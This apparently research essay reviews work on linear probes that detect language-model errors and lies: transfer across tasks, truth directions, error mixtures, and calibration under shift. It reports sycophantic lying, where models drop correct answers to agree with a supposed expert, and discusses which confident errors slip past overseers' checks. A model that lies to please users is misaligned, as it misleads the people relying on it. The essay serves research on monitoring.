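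- They took the six finished probes and looked for the weighted sum of their directions that worked best on the seventh task, using labels from that task. The result was still worse than a probe trained there.
- They trained a mixture of probes, in which a gating layer sends each activation to some of 16 small neural networks. It did no better on the seventh task than a plain linear probe trained on the same six, even when they chose its settings on the seventh.

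If a general error direction were easy to find, at least one of these methods should have found it, though six tasks is a small sample.

A probe can succeed on every task in its training data without finding a signal the tasks share. When Azizian and colleagues trained a single probe on all seven tasks, it did almost as well as seven separate probes, but adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well. In the two-number example, a probe with weights (1, 1) detects both trivia and arithmetic errors, although the two have nothing in common. A probe with thousands of weights can combine many such detectors.

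Azizian and colleagues also found that activations form separate clusters by task, and suggest this is why transfer fails. But the clusters alone can't explain a low AUROC. If every activation in a task shifts by the same vector *c*, every score shifts by w·c and the order of the answers stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

Even when directions do differ between datasets, the difference might come more from the datasets than from the errors. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* found cosines of at most 0.154 between directions from different datasets and considered two explanations: the datasets contain different types of error, or each has its own template and labelling habits. It then split TruthfulQA into two groups of question categories and found that the halves largely shared a direction. The paper favours the first explanation, but the halves also share a template and a labelling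 method, so both explanations predict this result.

### The case for a shared signal

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that a model contains many truth directions, ranging from ones that work in all domains to ones that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a blend of them. If they are right, poor transfer would show that ordinary training missed the general direction, which could still exist.

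They built sets of true and false statements of five types:

| Type of truth | Example of a true item |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 is less than 100 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly |
| Ethical | A judgement that an action is or is not wrong |

The main experiments presented these statements as replies from Llama 3.3 70B and averaged the model's activations over each reply. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type it was trained on, and probes trained on any one type transferred well to the other four. They also transferred to some existing tests of deception.

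The probes failed on sycophantic lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a supposed expert who favoured a particular answer. If the model dropped its original answer and agreed with the expert, they counted the reply as a lie. In the honest comparison cases, the expert favoured the model's original answer. The lies are therefore exactly the cases in which the expert disagrees with the model's original answer, and a probe trained on them might detect the disagreement. This could partly explain why sycophancy probes transfer so badly in the other direction.

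Another dataset reversed the usual relation between lying and falsehood. Its prompt asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement violated the user's expectation and counted as a lie. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. Flipping its sign would give 0.72, so the probe had captured a good deal of information about truth. The reversal is largely expected when true statements are labeled as lies.

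Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, including both kinds of lying, and it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They take this as proof that general directions exist. It does prove that one direction can work on all these datasets, but that direction could be a sum of unrelated detectors. The same is true of the result Azizian and colleagues obtained with seven tasks.

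Their erasure experiments look inside the blend. After training a probe, one can remove its direction from every activation:

h′ = h − (ŵ·h)ŵ, where ŵ = w / ‖w‖

Once a probe's direction is removed from the activations, the probe gives them all the same score, and a new probe has to find another direction. Ying and colleagues first did this repeatedly with probes trained on all domains. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of the examples correctly, depending on the domain, and the next few also did well in every domain. These directions are exactly orthogonal to one another, yet each separates true from false in the same domains. A low cosine between two probe directions therefore doesn't by itself show that they detect separate signals.

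One experiment removed the general directions, then those shared by smaller groups of domains, and then trained probes on single domains. Most of the directions these probes found worked on the domain they were trained on but were near chance on others. A second experiment used LEACE, a method that erases everything a linear probe could use to predict a given label. After erasing one truth type, probes for the other types were still almost perfect on their own domains, but they now transferred to some domains and failed on others. Some groups of domains therefore seem to share directions that the rest lack.

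The most convincing evidence for a shared signal is still the simple transfer among the five truth types, because a probe trained on definitions couldn't have learned a separate detector for fiction. Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the statements, so the false ones might share a quirk of style. But the ethical items came from another source in a different format, and transfer worked there too.

Ying and colleagues also pushed a smaller model's activations along some of these directions while it assessed answers to factual questions. Most directions from single domains slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, while the general direction reduced it. They suggest that the general directions may be combinations of specific ones, useful for monitoring even if the model doesn't rely on them. This suggestion is quite close to the view of Azizian and colleagues.

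### Measuring similarity where the data vary

Ying and colleagues propose a better measure of how alike two probes are. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here w_A comes from the probe being transferred and w_B from a probe trained on the new dataset. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication gives a single number. Σ is the covariance matrix of the new dataset's activations. Its diagonal contains the variance of each number in the activation, and the other entries measure how pairs of numbers vary together.

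The formula's numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the new data, and the two square roots are the standard deviations of those scores, so the formula gives the correlation between the scores. If all the numbers in the activation had the same variance and were uncorrelated, this correlation would equal the cosine between the two probes' directions.

Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers, with variances of 100 and 1. Here are two pairs of probes:

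| w_A | w_B | Ordinary cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, −3) | −0.80 | 0.83 |
| (1, 10) | (−1, 10) | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The two probes in the top row will mostly agree, because they give the same weight to the first number, which varies ten times as much as the second. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, whereas their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.80, which suggests nearly opposite probes. In the bottom row, the weights point almost the same way, but they differ slightly on the number that varies most, so the scores are uncorrelated.

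Real activations are similarly lopsided. Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations they studied vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A straight line fitted to the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the test on 24 datasets, three models and several layers, and R² was always above 0.93.

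Their follow-up also explains why the fit is so close. Let *s* be the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a class. If the scores are bell-shaped, the classes are equally common and the new dataset's own probe separates them very well, then:

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With *s* = 1, the cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76, and with *s* = 2 they are 0.71 and 0.92. These points lie close to the line 0.5 + 0.56 × cos_Σ. Under these conditions, the expression for the cosine is also the standard formula for the correlation between a score and a two-valued label. The output of a near-perfect reference probe nearly matches the labels, so comparing another probe with it amounts to testing that probe on the labels. This makes the R² of 0.98 much less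 surprising.

The measure is of limited use as a warning before deployment. Σ can be estimated from unlabelled activations on the new task, but w_B requires labelled ones, and anyone who has those can compute the AUROC directly. The follow-up proposes finding w_B without labels but leaves this to future work. Error probes face further problems because the fit weakens when one class is rare, as errors often are, and when the reference is a simple difference between averages, like the directions of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues.

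The measure weakens part of Azizian and colleagues' argument, since probes can agree even when their ordinary cosine is low. The failures they observed still stand, because those were measured by AUROC on real answers.

### Layers, instructions and harder questions

A direction can also change within one subject. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used statements about which cities are in which countries and added steps one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on its own task from the fourth of 32 layers. But on negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), its AUROC at layers 4 to 10 was about 0, meaning it ranked nearly all false statements above true ones. In the middle layers it handled both. The probe in the early layers had apparently learned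 whether the city and country belong together, and negation reverses what that implies about truth. Someone who chose a layer by testing only on the original task could easily pick one of these early layers.

Adding steps to a task caused a different failure. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on statements about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. For arithmetic, probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The activations of true and false statements overlapped more as steps were added, so at some point there may be little linear signal left for any direction to capture. Tasks with more steps also have longer statements, so difficulty was not the only thing that changed.

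Yet probes trained on one-step equations scored 0.96 on simple facts at layer 25, which is hard to reconcile with a strict separation between arithmetic and factual knowledge. The score rose to 1.0 when the prompt first asked whether the statement was correct. The same instruction made the directions for simple facts almost orthogonal to those found without it. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) compared statements with and without an accompanying passage in four models. The two truth directions were nearly orthogonal in early layers and closest in the middle ones, but never identical. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the direction more than passages that agreed with it. Both findings are based on ordinary angles, so part of the apparent turning may not affect a probe's scores.

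### Directions before and after post-training

Developers train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. Ying and colleagues found that post-training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods. In the base versions of Llama's 70B and 8B models, probes trained on statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the post-trained versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. In two Qwen models, the change appeared only when the probes had a much stronger penalty on large weights, so its size depends on the probe's training.

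In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and found that post-training barely changed the truth direction for simple factual statements. In Llama, probes trained on the base model classified the post-trained model's activations about as well as probes trained on the post-trained model itself, with differences of at most 4 percentage points on six datasets. However, the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed a great deal.

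The two studies are compatible, because the direction for plain facts may stay the same while the direction for sycophancy moves away from it. A probe that still works on simple facts after a model update may therefore have stopped working on other kinds of falsehood, and a quick check on facts would not reveal this. Neither study tested whether probes for the model's own mistakes still work after an update.

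### Statements and the model's own answers

The two sides use different data and labels. Most of Ying and colleagues' data are statements the model didn't write, and the examples that are its own replies are labelled by whether it was lying. Azizian and colleagues use the model's own answers, labelled by whether they are correct. Poulis and colleagues note the same division in the wider literature.

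The difference matters because a model given the sentence "Berlin is the capital of France" almost certainly encodes the fact needed to reject it, whereas a model that makes its own mistake often lacks the relevant fact. A direction that separates what the model represents as true from what it represents as false would then classify the mistake as true. An error probe would have to rely on other signs, such as uncertainty or a faulty calculation, and these could easily differ by task. A general truth direction could therefore exist and still miss most of the model's own errors.

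The main question is whether the direction that separates statements a model knows to be true from those it knows to be false also picks out the model's own mistakes. We can't tell from Ying and colleagues' data, because the false statements are mostly easy ones. Azizian and colleagues' data can show that an error probe fails elsewhere, but not whether it fails on mistakes the model could have recognised. Their models are also much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, so size could explain some of the disagreement.

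*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separates probes that track correctness from probes that track the model's opinion. It compares wrong answers that the model says are right with right answers that it says are wrong. The two kinds of probe will rank these answers in opposite orders.

A decisive experiment could combine this design with the seven tasks, in both a small and a large model. Researchers would collect the model's own answers and present each one to it as a statement. Using six of the tasks, they would train one probe on the answers and another on the statements, then test both, without retraining, on answers to the seventh. The results should separate errors the model rejects from errors it endorses.

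If both probes caught only the rejected errors, they would share a signal, but only for mistakes the model can already recognise. If they also caught endorsed errors, correctness would have a common direction. If they missed both kinds while a probe trained on the seventh task caught them, Azizian and colleagues would be right about the errors an overseer needs to find.

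## Why one label hides several kinds of error

Someone training an error probe gives the same label, "wrong", to mistakes that differ in more than whether the model would reject or endorse them. A model may guess incorrectly where an obscure person was born. It may drop a digit in a sum even though it knows how to add. It may say, every time it is asked, that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he made his career. Or it may work through a mathematics problem that it would not solve in a hundred attempts.

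There is no strong reason to expect these mistakes to look alike in the activations. If they don't, a probe's score depends on how many of each kind the test set contains, so the score can fall on a new dataset even if each kind of error looks the same there.

### How the mixture changes the score

Suppose a probe, at a fixed threshold, flags 90% of guesses and 20% of firmly held falsehoods. If *m* is the share of errors that are guesses, then:

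true-positive rate = 0.9m + 0.2(1 − m)

| Guesses | Firm falsehoods | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 76% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 20% | 80% | 34% |

The probe's ability to detect each kind of error is the same in every row. Improving the model can even make a probe look worse by changing the mix of errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 80 are wrong guesses and 20 are firm falsehoods, and the probe flags 76 of these 100 errors. A better model makes only 20 wrong guesses but still produces 20 firm falsehoods. The probe now flags 22 of 40 errors, or 55%, and 16 of the 18 it misses are firm falsehoods.

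AUROC has the same weakness. A higher error rate alone doesn't change it, but a different mixture of errors does, because each pair contains one wrong answer of one kind or the other:

AUROC = m × AUROC(guesses) + (1 − m) × AUROC(falsehoods)

Each term on the right-hand side compares one kind of error with the correct answers. Because the total is a weighted average of these terms, changing the mix of errors cannot lower it below the score for the hardest kind. If a probe's signal reverses on a new dataset, something other than the mix must have changed, unless the signal was already reversed for one kind of error.

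Medical tests have a version of this problem. Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978) that a test evaluated on clear-cut cases of a disease may do much worse on milder ones. Lachs, Nachamkin and colleagues measured this spectrum effect in a dipstick test for urinary infections in *Spectrum Bias in the Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests* (1992). The dipstick detected 92% of infections among patients whose symptoms already made an infection likely but only 56% among the other patients, so it will be less sensitive in a clinic that sees mostly vague symptoms.

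In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied the equivalent problem in image classifiers. They call it hidden stratification because the subgroups that matter have no labels of their own. One classifier for collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for untreated patients.

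### Asking the same question many times

Repeated answers to the same question can show which kind of error a model is making, which a single answer rarely does. Orgad and colleagues asked a model each TriviaQA question 30 times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and sorted the questions into types by the pattern of answers. They then trained probes to tell each type from all the others, using the activations from one further answer generated without randomness.

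| Type | Pattern in 30 answers | AUROC in four models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | At least half are refusals | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | At least half are right | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half give the same wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | Right and wrong answers appear about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

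Consistently incorrect questions were the hardest type to recognise in all four models, though by only 0.01 in two of them. These scores don't measure how well a probe separates wrong answers from right ones. The difficulty may partly come from the limits of a linear probe. If the activations mainly reflect how settled an answer is, questions with many answers would lie at one end of a scale and consistently correct ones at the other. A linear probe could separate either end from the rest, but it would have trouble picking out a type in the middle, where consistently incorrect questions might lie.

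Another experiment in the same paper suggests that an error probe can detect repeated errors. Orgad and colleagues used their probe to choose the best of the 30 answers. Accuracy rose sharply on several types of question, by 30 to 40 points in some cases. The types that improved included questions where the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer but had produced the right one at least once. The method can't help when the right answer never appears.

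Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared the detection of stable and unstable errors. They call an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same as the model's original wrong answer. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they built two test sets from TriviaQA and two from SciQ, a set of science questions. In each pair, the errors in one set were all self-consistent and those in the other were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same right answers. They trained a separate probe for each kind of error.

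| Errors | Probe, internal test | Probe from the other dataset | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistent | 0.75–0.86 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Inconsistent | 0.86–0.96 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.82–0.92 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because the sampled answers agree. The probes do much better, but their performance drops more on these errors when they are transferred. Averaged over the eight comparisons, moving a probe between the two datasets lowered its AUROC by about 0.06 on self-consistent errors and 0.02 on inconsistent ones. So a probe can seem to transfer well between two sets of factual questions mainly because most of the errors in both are inconsistent.

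Larger models do not seem to make fewer self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The self-consistent share of all errors must therefore have grown, as in the example of the improved model. The models date from 2024, so the same trend may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

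### Falsehoods that resemble memories

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model can produce a stable falsehood in the same way as a fact, which would explain why a probe struggles with it. In their Obama example, "Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text. This association helps the model when someone asks where Obama studied, but misleads it when the question is where he was born.

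To separate two kinds of error, researchers gave two models 12,293 factual sentences to complete, then blocked later tokens from receiving information from the tokens that name the subject. They called an error associated if the block changed the model's next-token prediction more than it did for the average correct answer. They called the other errors unassociated, because those answers depended little on the subject. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

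A probe on the last token separated unassociated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.93 in Llama and 0.92 in Mistral 7B. For associated errors, it scored only 0.69 and 0.63. The probability the model gave its answer did no better than chance on associated errors, at 0.49 and 0.46.

The sorting method itself creates some of this gap. It labels an error as associated if the error depends on the subject at least as strongly as a typical right answer does, so one would expect these errors to resemble right answers in the activations too. But Cheang and colleagues also found the resemblance when they disturbed parts of the computation that they had not used for sorting.

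The mix of these errors changes with the subject's popularity. Among the least-viewed third of subjects on Wikipedia, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most-viewed third, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated, so associated errors made up about 29% of all errors. If the AUROC stayed at 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated ones, this change alone would lower the overall AUROC from 0.93 to 0.86. But each of those scores comes from a probe trained on one kind of error, and a probe trained on both might score differently. When Cheang and colleagues trained on a mixture, the AUROC for unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8, though the mixed training set also contained fewer unassociated errors, which could explain some of the drop.

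In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) created the misleading associations themselves by inventing 20,000 people and linking surnames to attributes such as birthplace. A person's attribute followed from the surname with probability ρ and was random otherwise. After training small language models on texts about half of these people, they asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from that half and 2,000 others created by changing a middle name. The detectors had to distinguish answers about people in the training texts from answers about those with altered names.

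When ρ was 0, some detectors worked well. At 0.9, most of them failed, including linear probes. The same happened when the researchers continued training an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. A model that has learned the surname rule can answer confidently about an unfamiliar person, and its answer about someone whose details it has memorized will usually follow the same rule.

This test is harsher than it looks because it counts any birthplace given for a nonexistent person as a hallucination. At a ρ of 0.9, the surname rule would give the right answer for about nine in ten real people, but a detector that accepted the rule's answer for a nonexistent person would still be wrong by the test's labels.

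The researchers also tested two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Here they could not set ρ, so they estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia:

J = articles that mention both names / articles that mention at least one

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The model answered the Association for Computing Machinery, but the right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The phrase "computer scientist" has an overlap of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Detectors became less accurate as the overlap between question and answer increased, and most did barely better than chance in the top fifth by overlap.

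Wang and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified learner. In part of their data, a visible feature gives the label (+1 or −1) correctly 99% of the time, so the best prediction there is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98 in absolute value. With enough data, a learner that generalises well will make predictions close to this even for cases it has never seen. Any fixed confidence threshold below 0.98 will then accept these predictions. The proof is about confidence in the output, so a probe might still find some other sign of error in the activations.

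### Three ways to get a mathematics problem wrong

Factual questions leave out mistakes made partway through a long calculation. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, published in October 2026, examines these mistakes in Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with reasoning mode on. Each model made 144,000 attempts at 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The smaller model got about 20% of its attempts wrong, and the larger model about 17%.

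The researchers cut each wrong attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. They then restarted the model from many of these points, usually eight times and sometimes 16, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. These restarts are called rollouts. For each point *t* they took the best success rate found there or at any later point:

V*(t) = max(p(t), p(t+1), …, p(T))

Here p(t) is the success rate from point *t*, and *T* is the end of the attempt. Suppose the rollouts give these results:

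| Point | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes out of 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| V* | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The attempt became hopeless at step 4, where V* first fell to 0.1 or below. The zero at step 2 was bad luck, because the model could still succeed from step 3. An attempt counts as a capability gap if V* is that low from the start, meaning the problem seems to be beyond the model. It counts as a near miss if V* never falls that low. The remaining attempts, like this one, were spoiled by a single step.

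The main probe was a small network trained in the usual way, on whether the final answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A text baseline built on eleven features, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 (4B) and 0.77 (8B). The researchers had decided beforehand that a probe would have to exceed the baseline by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations. The differences were clearly above zero but only about 0.035 and 0.036, so the probe failed this test. Adding its score to the text features raised their AUROC by about 0.04, so the activations probably contain a little information that the text features don't.

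These AUROCs don't show the large differences between the three kinds of failure. The next table shows how many wrong attempts the probe missed by giving them at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Kind of failure | Share of errors, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of errors, 8B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 72% | 53% | 80% |
| Spoiled by one step | 39% | 71% | 38% | 81% |
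| Near miss | 5% | 49% | 9% | 47% |

The miss rates are high partly because most attempts were right, so even a well-calibrated probe will seldom estimate a chance of success below 50%. But the same threshold applies to all three rows, and the probe did best on the rarest kind of error. It would look far more sensitive on a test set of near misses than on one of spoiled attempts.

Question difficulty, which confounds many other tests, does not fully account for the difference. After the researchers controlled for difficulty, length, answer position and the model's initial chance of success, the 8B probe still failed to detect spoiled attempts 12.5 percentage points more often than near misses. For the 4B model, the gap was only 3.7 points, below the 8 points they had set as the smallest effect worth counting.

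A second probe read the same activations, but for wrong attempts it was trained on rollout success rates. When a spoiled attempt and a near miss from the 8B model were paired at random, the ordinary probe rated the spoiled attempt more likely to be right 76% of the time, while the second probe did so 40% of the time. The second probe's AUROC for detecting errors in general was only about 0.025 lower than the ordinary probe's. Two probes with similar overall scores can therefore miss quite different kinds of error.

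The new labels probably caused the reversal, because training on them rewards higher ratings for near misses. The researchers think so too, but the two probes also differed in their attention pattern, the weight they gave each step and their training schedule. One guess about why the ordinary probe gives spoiled attempts high scores is that a model can reason smoothly from a false step to a false answer, while a near miss may still show signs of doubt at the end.

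The evidence has some weak points. For about half the attempts, the activation meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. Labels based on 8 or 16 rollouts are also noisy, which may help explain why no single probe located the spoiling step better than a rule based only on the attempt's length. "Capability gap" means only that the sampled rollouts failed, so the model may be able to solve some of these problems.

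### The errors an overseer most needs to find

Most of the other checks an overseer might use will miss a falsehood that a model states confidently and consistently. Readers have no reason to doubt the wording, and asking again or taking a majority vote produces the same answer. If Cheang and colleagues are right about popular subjects, people will also meet these errors more often than tests full of obscure questions suggest.

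Those other checks also change the mix of errors that reaches the probe, so the overseer needs to know how well the probe detects the errors they miss. Suppose the overseer of the earlier model, with its 80 wrong guesses and 20 firm falsehoods, first samples several answers and catches 70 of the guesses. Ten guesses and 20 falsehoods remain. The probe flags nine of the guesses and four of the falsehoods, or 43% of the remaining errors, compared with 76% when it was tested alone. Even 43% is optimistic, because the guesses that the first check missed are probably harder to detect than average.

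*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence on that question. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters answered questions by finding figures in a company's financial report and calculating with them. Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On the larger dataset, FinQA, between 5% and 19% of all answers were confident and wrong. Among confident answers, linear probes had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.62 for the best single signal from the model's output. In two of the three models, the probe was almost as good on confident answers as on all answers.

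The advantage was largest when the model had the right figures but calculated wrongly, or gave a result with the wrong sign. This may be why the results look better than Cheang and colleagues', since a faulty calculation could leave traces that a misleading memory does not. However, a probe that read only the question and the report, before the model wrote anything, reached 0.70 to 0.73, so much of the signal may reflect how hard the question is. The same kind of probe trained on a network with random weights scored about 0.63 in a pilot test over all answers, which is a fairer baseline than 0.5.

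The gain is still useful to a reviewer with limited time. Checking the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the probe ranked as most suspicious would catch 40% of the confident errors, compared with 23% when ranking by the model's own verdict on its answers. But the probes did not transfer between FinQA and a second set of financial questions. Their AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, and they usually performed worse than the output signals on the new dataset.

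Tan and colleagues suggest reading a second model's activations. Different models seldom share their stable errors: of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same one consistently. So they gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on each model's activations, and combined the scores:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

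With λ chosen on validation data, the internal AUROCs on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The average after transfer also rose, from about 0.75 to 0.83.

Most of this gain may come from using a more knowledgeable model. For answers from Qwen2.5 7B to SciQ questions, the first model's probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, and the combination scored 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, which gives the first model no weight. Small second models helped too, but only by 0.01 to 0.02. The method loses much of a probe's advantage in compute, because a large model has to read every answer. An overseer with enough compute for that could also ask the large model the question and compare answers. The method offers little when the supervised model is already the strongest one available, or when both models learned the same falsehood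 from the same text.

Teaching the model to refuse also works better for unassociated errors than for associated ones. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those that produced associated errors. Training it on associated errors instead raised the 28% to only 33%.

Collecting examples of every kind of error would be hard, so it matters whether a probe can recognise kinds missing from its training data. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports that linear probes on the middle layers of language models could sometimes detect types of mistake in calls to software tools that they had not seen in training. This is evidence against the idea that every kind of error needs its own detector, though all the mistakes came from one fairly narrow activity.

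Researchers could also create the missing examples by inserting errors, but an inserted error may be yet another kind of error. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), researchers inserted mistakes into text that five models then reasoned from. A linear probe detected these mistakes with an AUROC above 0.98, but it could not predict which ones would make the final answer wrong.

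## Why a good ranking can still give bad alarms

An overseer acts on alarms, which go off when a probe's score crosses a threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while the alarms become useless. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe for Ministral 8B failed this way on questions about cities.

In the simplest case, every score shifts by the same amount. The probe in the next table scores six answers by w·h + b, before the sigmoid, and flags any answer that scores above 1.2.

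| Answer | Truth | Original score | All scores + 2 | All scores − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 3.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| B | wrong | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| C | right | 1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| D | wrong | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| E | right | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| F | right | −2.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 |
| **Wrong answers flagged** | | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| **Right answers flagged** | | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
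| **AUROC** | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

An upward shift in scores multiplies false alarms more when the threshold is strict. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve, and 1% of them lie above the threshold. If every score rises by one standard deviation, 9.2% will lie above it, about nine times as many. With a threshold set for 5%, the same shift raises the share to 26%, about five times as many.

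Alarms at a fixed threshold can go wrong when the error rate changes, when new inputs shift the scores, or when someone changes the model. A new dataset often changes the error rate and shifts the scores at the same time, but these two problems need different remedies.

### A changed error rate

Precision is the share of alarms that point to real errors. It depends on the operating point and on the error rate π:

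precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, and a probe catches 80% of the errors, or 400 of 500. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 right answers, so its precision is 400/495, or 81%. With a false-positive rate of 15%, it flags 1,425 right answers and its precision is 22%. The same calculation for other error rates gives:

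| Error rate | Errors caught | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 15% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 of 2,000 | 95% | 57% |
| 5% | 400 of 500 | 81% | 22% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 45% | 5% |

Within each column, the probe separates right from wrong answers equally well in every row. Its alarms become less trustworthy only because errors become rarer. A probe that works well on a weak model can therefore give reviewers mostly false alarms on a stronger one.

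A change in the error rate also makes the probe's probabilities inaccurate, but they can be corrected if the scores within each group, right answers and wrong answers, are distributed as before. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability. The corrected odds are the predicted odds multiplied by the new odds of an error and divided by the old ones. Suppose half the training answers were wrong but only 5% are wrong in use. The old odds of an error are 1 and the new odds are 0.05/0.95, so a p(error) of 0.9, which has odds of 9, is corrected to odds of 0.47, or a probability of 0.32. The correction doesn't change the ranking of the answers, and it needs only an estimate of the new error rate, which an overseer can get by checking a random sample.

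### Scores that shift on new inputs

Translating a question changes its language but keeps its content. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) used translation to test probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. They trained linear probes on two 8-billion-parameter models answering short questions in one language, then tested the probes unchanged in five others. The probes generally ranked answers better when the two languages were more closely related. Their calibration, however, was better when the model's accuracy was more similar in the two languages. The researchers think this is because similar accuracy means a smaller change in the error rate.

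Differences in accuracy alone can't explain the worst cases. On one question set, Llama 3.1 8B answered 27% of the French questions correctly and 24% of the Spanish ones. A probe trained on French and applied at the end of the answer still ranked Spanish answers well, with an AUROC of 0.77. But its expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, rose from 0.11 in French to 0.54 in Spanish, compared with 0.12 for a probe trained on Spanish. The three-point difference in accuracy could add only about 0.03 by itself, so the scores must also have shifted.

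Choosing a probe by AUROC can mean picking the one with less trustworthy probabilities. In the same Spanish test, a probe that read the end of the question had a lower AUROC than the other probe, at 0.64, but also a lower calibration error, at 0.20.

In the other study, *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 mathematics problems into nine languages. Qwen3-4B's success rate ranged from 72% in English to 15% in Swahili. Across the nine translations, a probe trained on English had an average AUROC of 0.729, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language. But the English probe's calibration error was four times as high, at 0.125 compared with 0.031.

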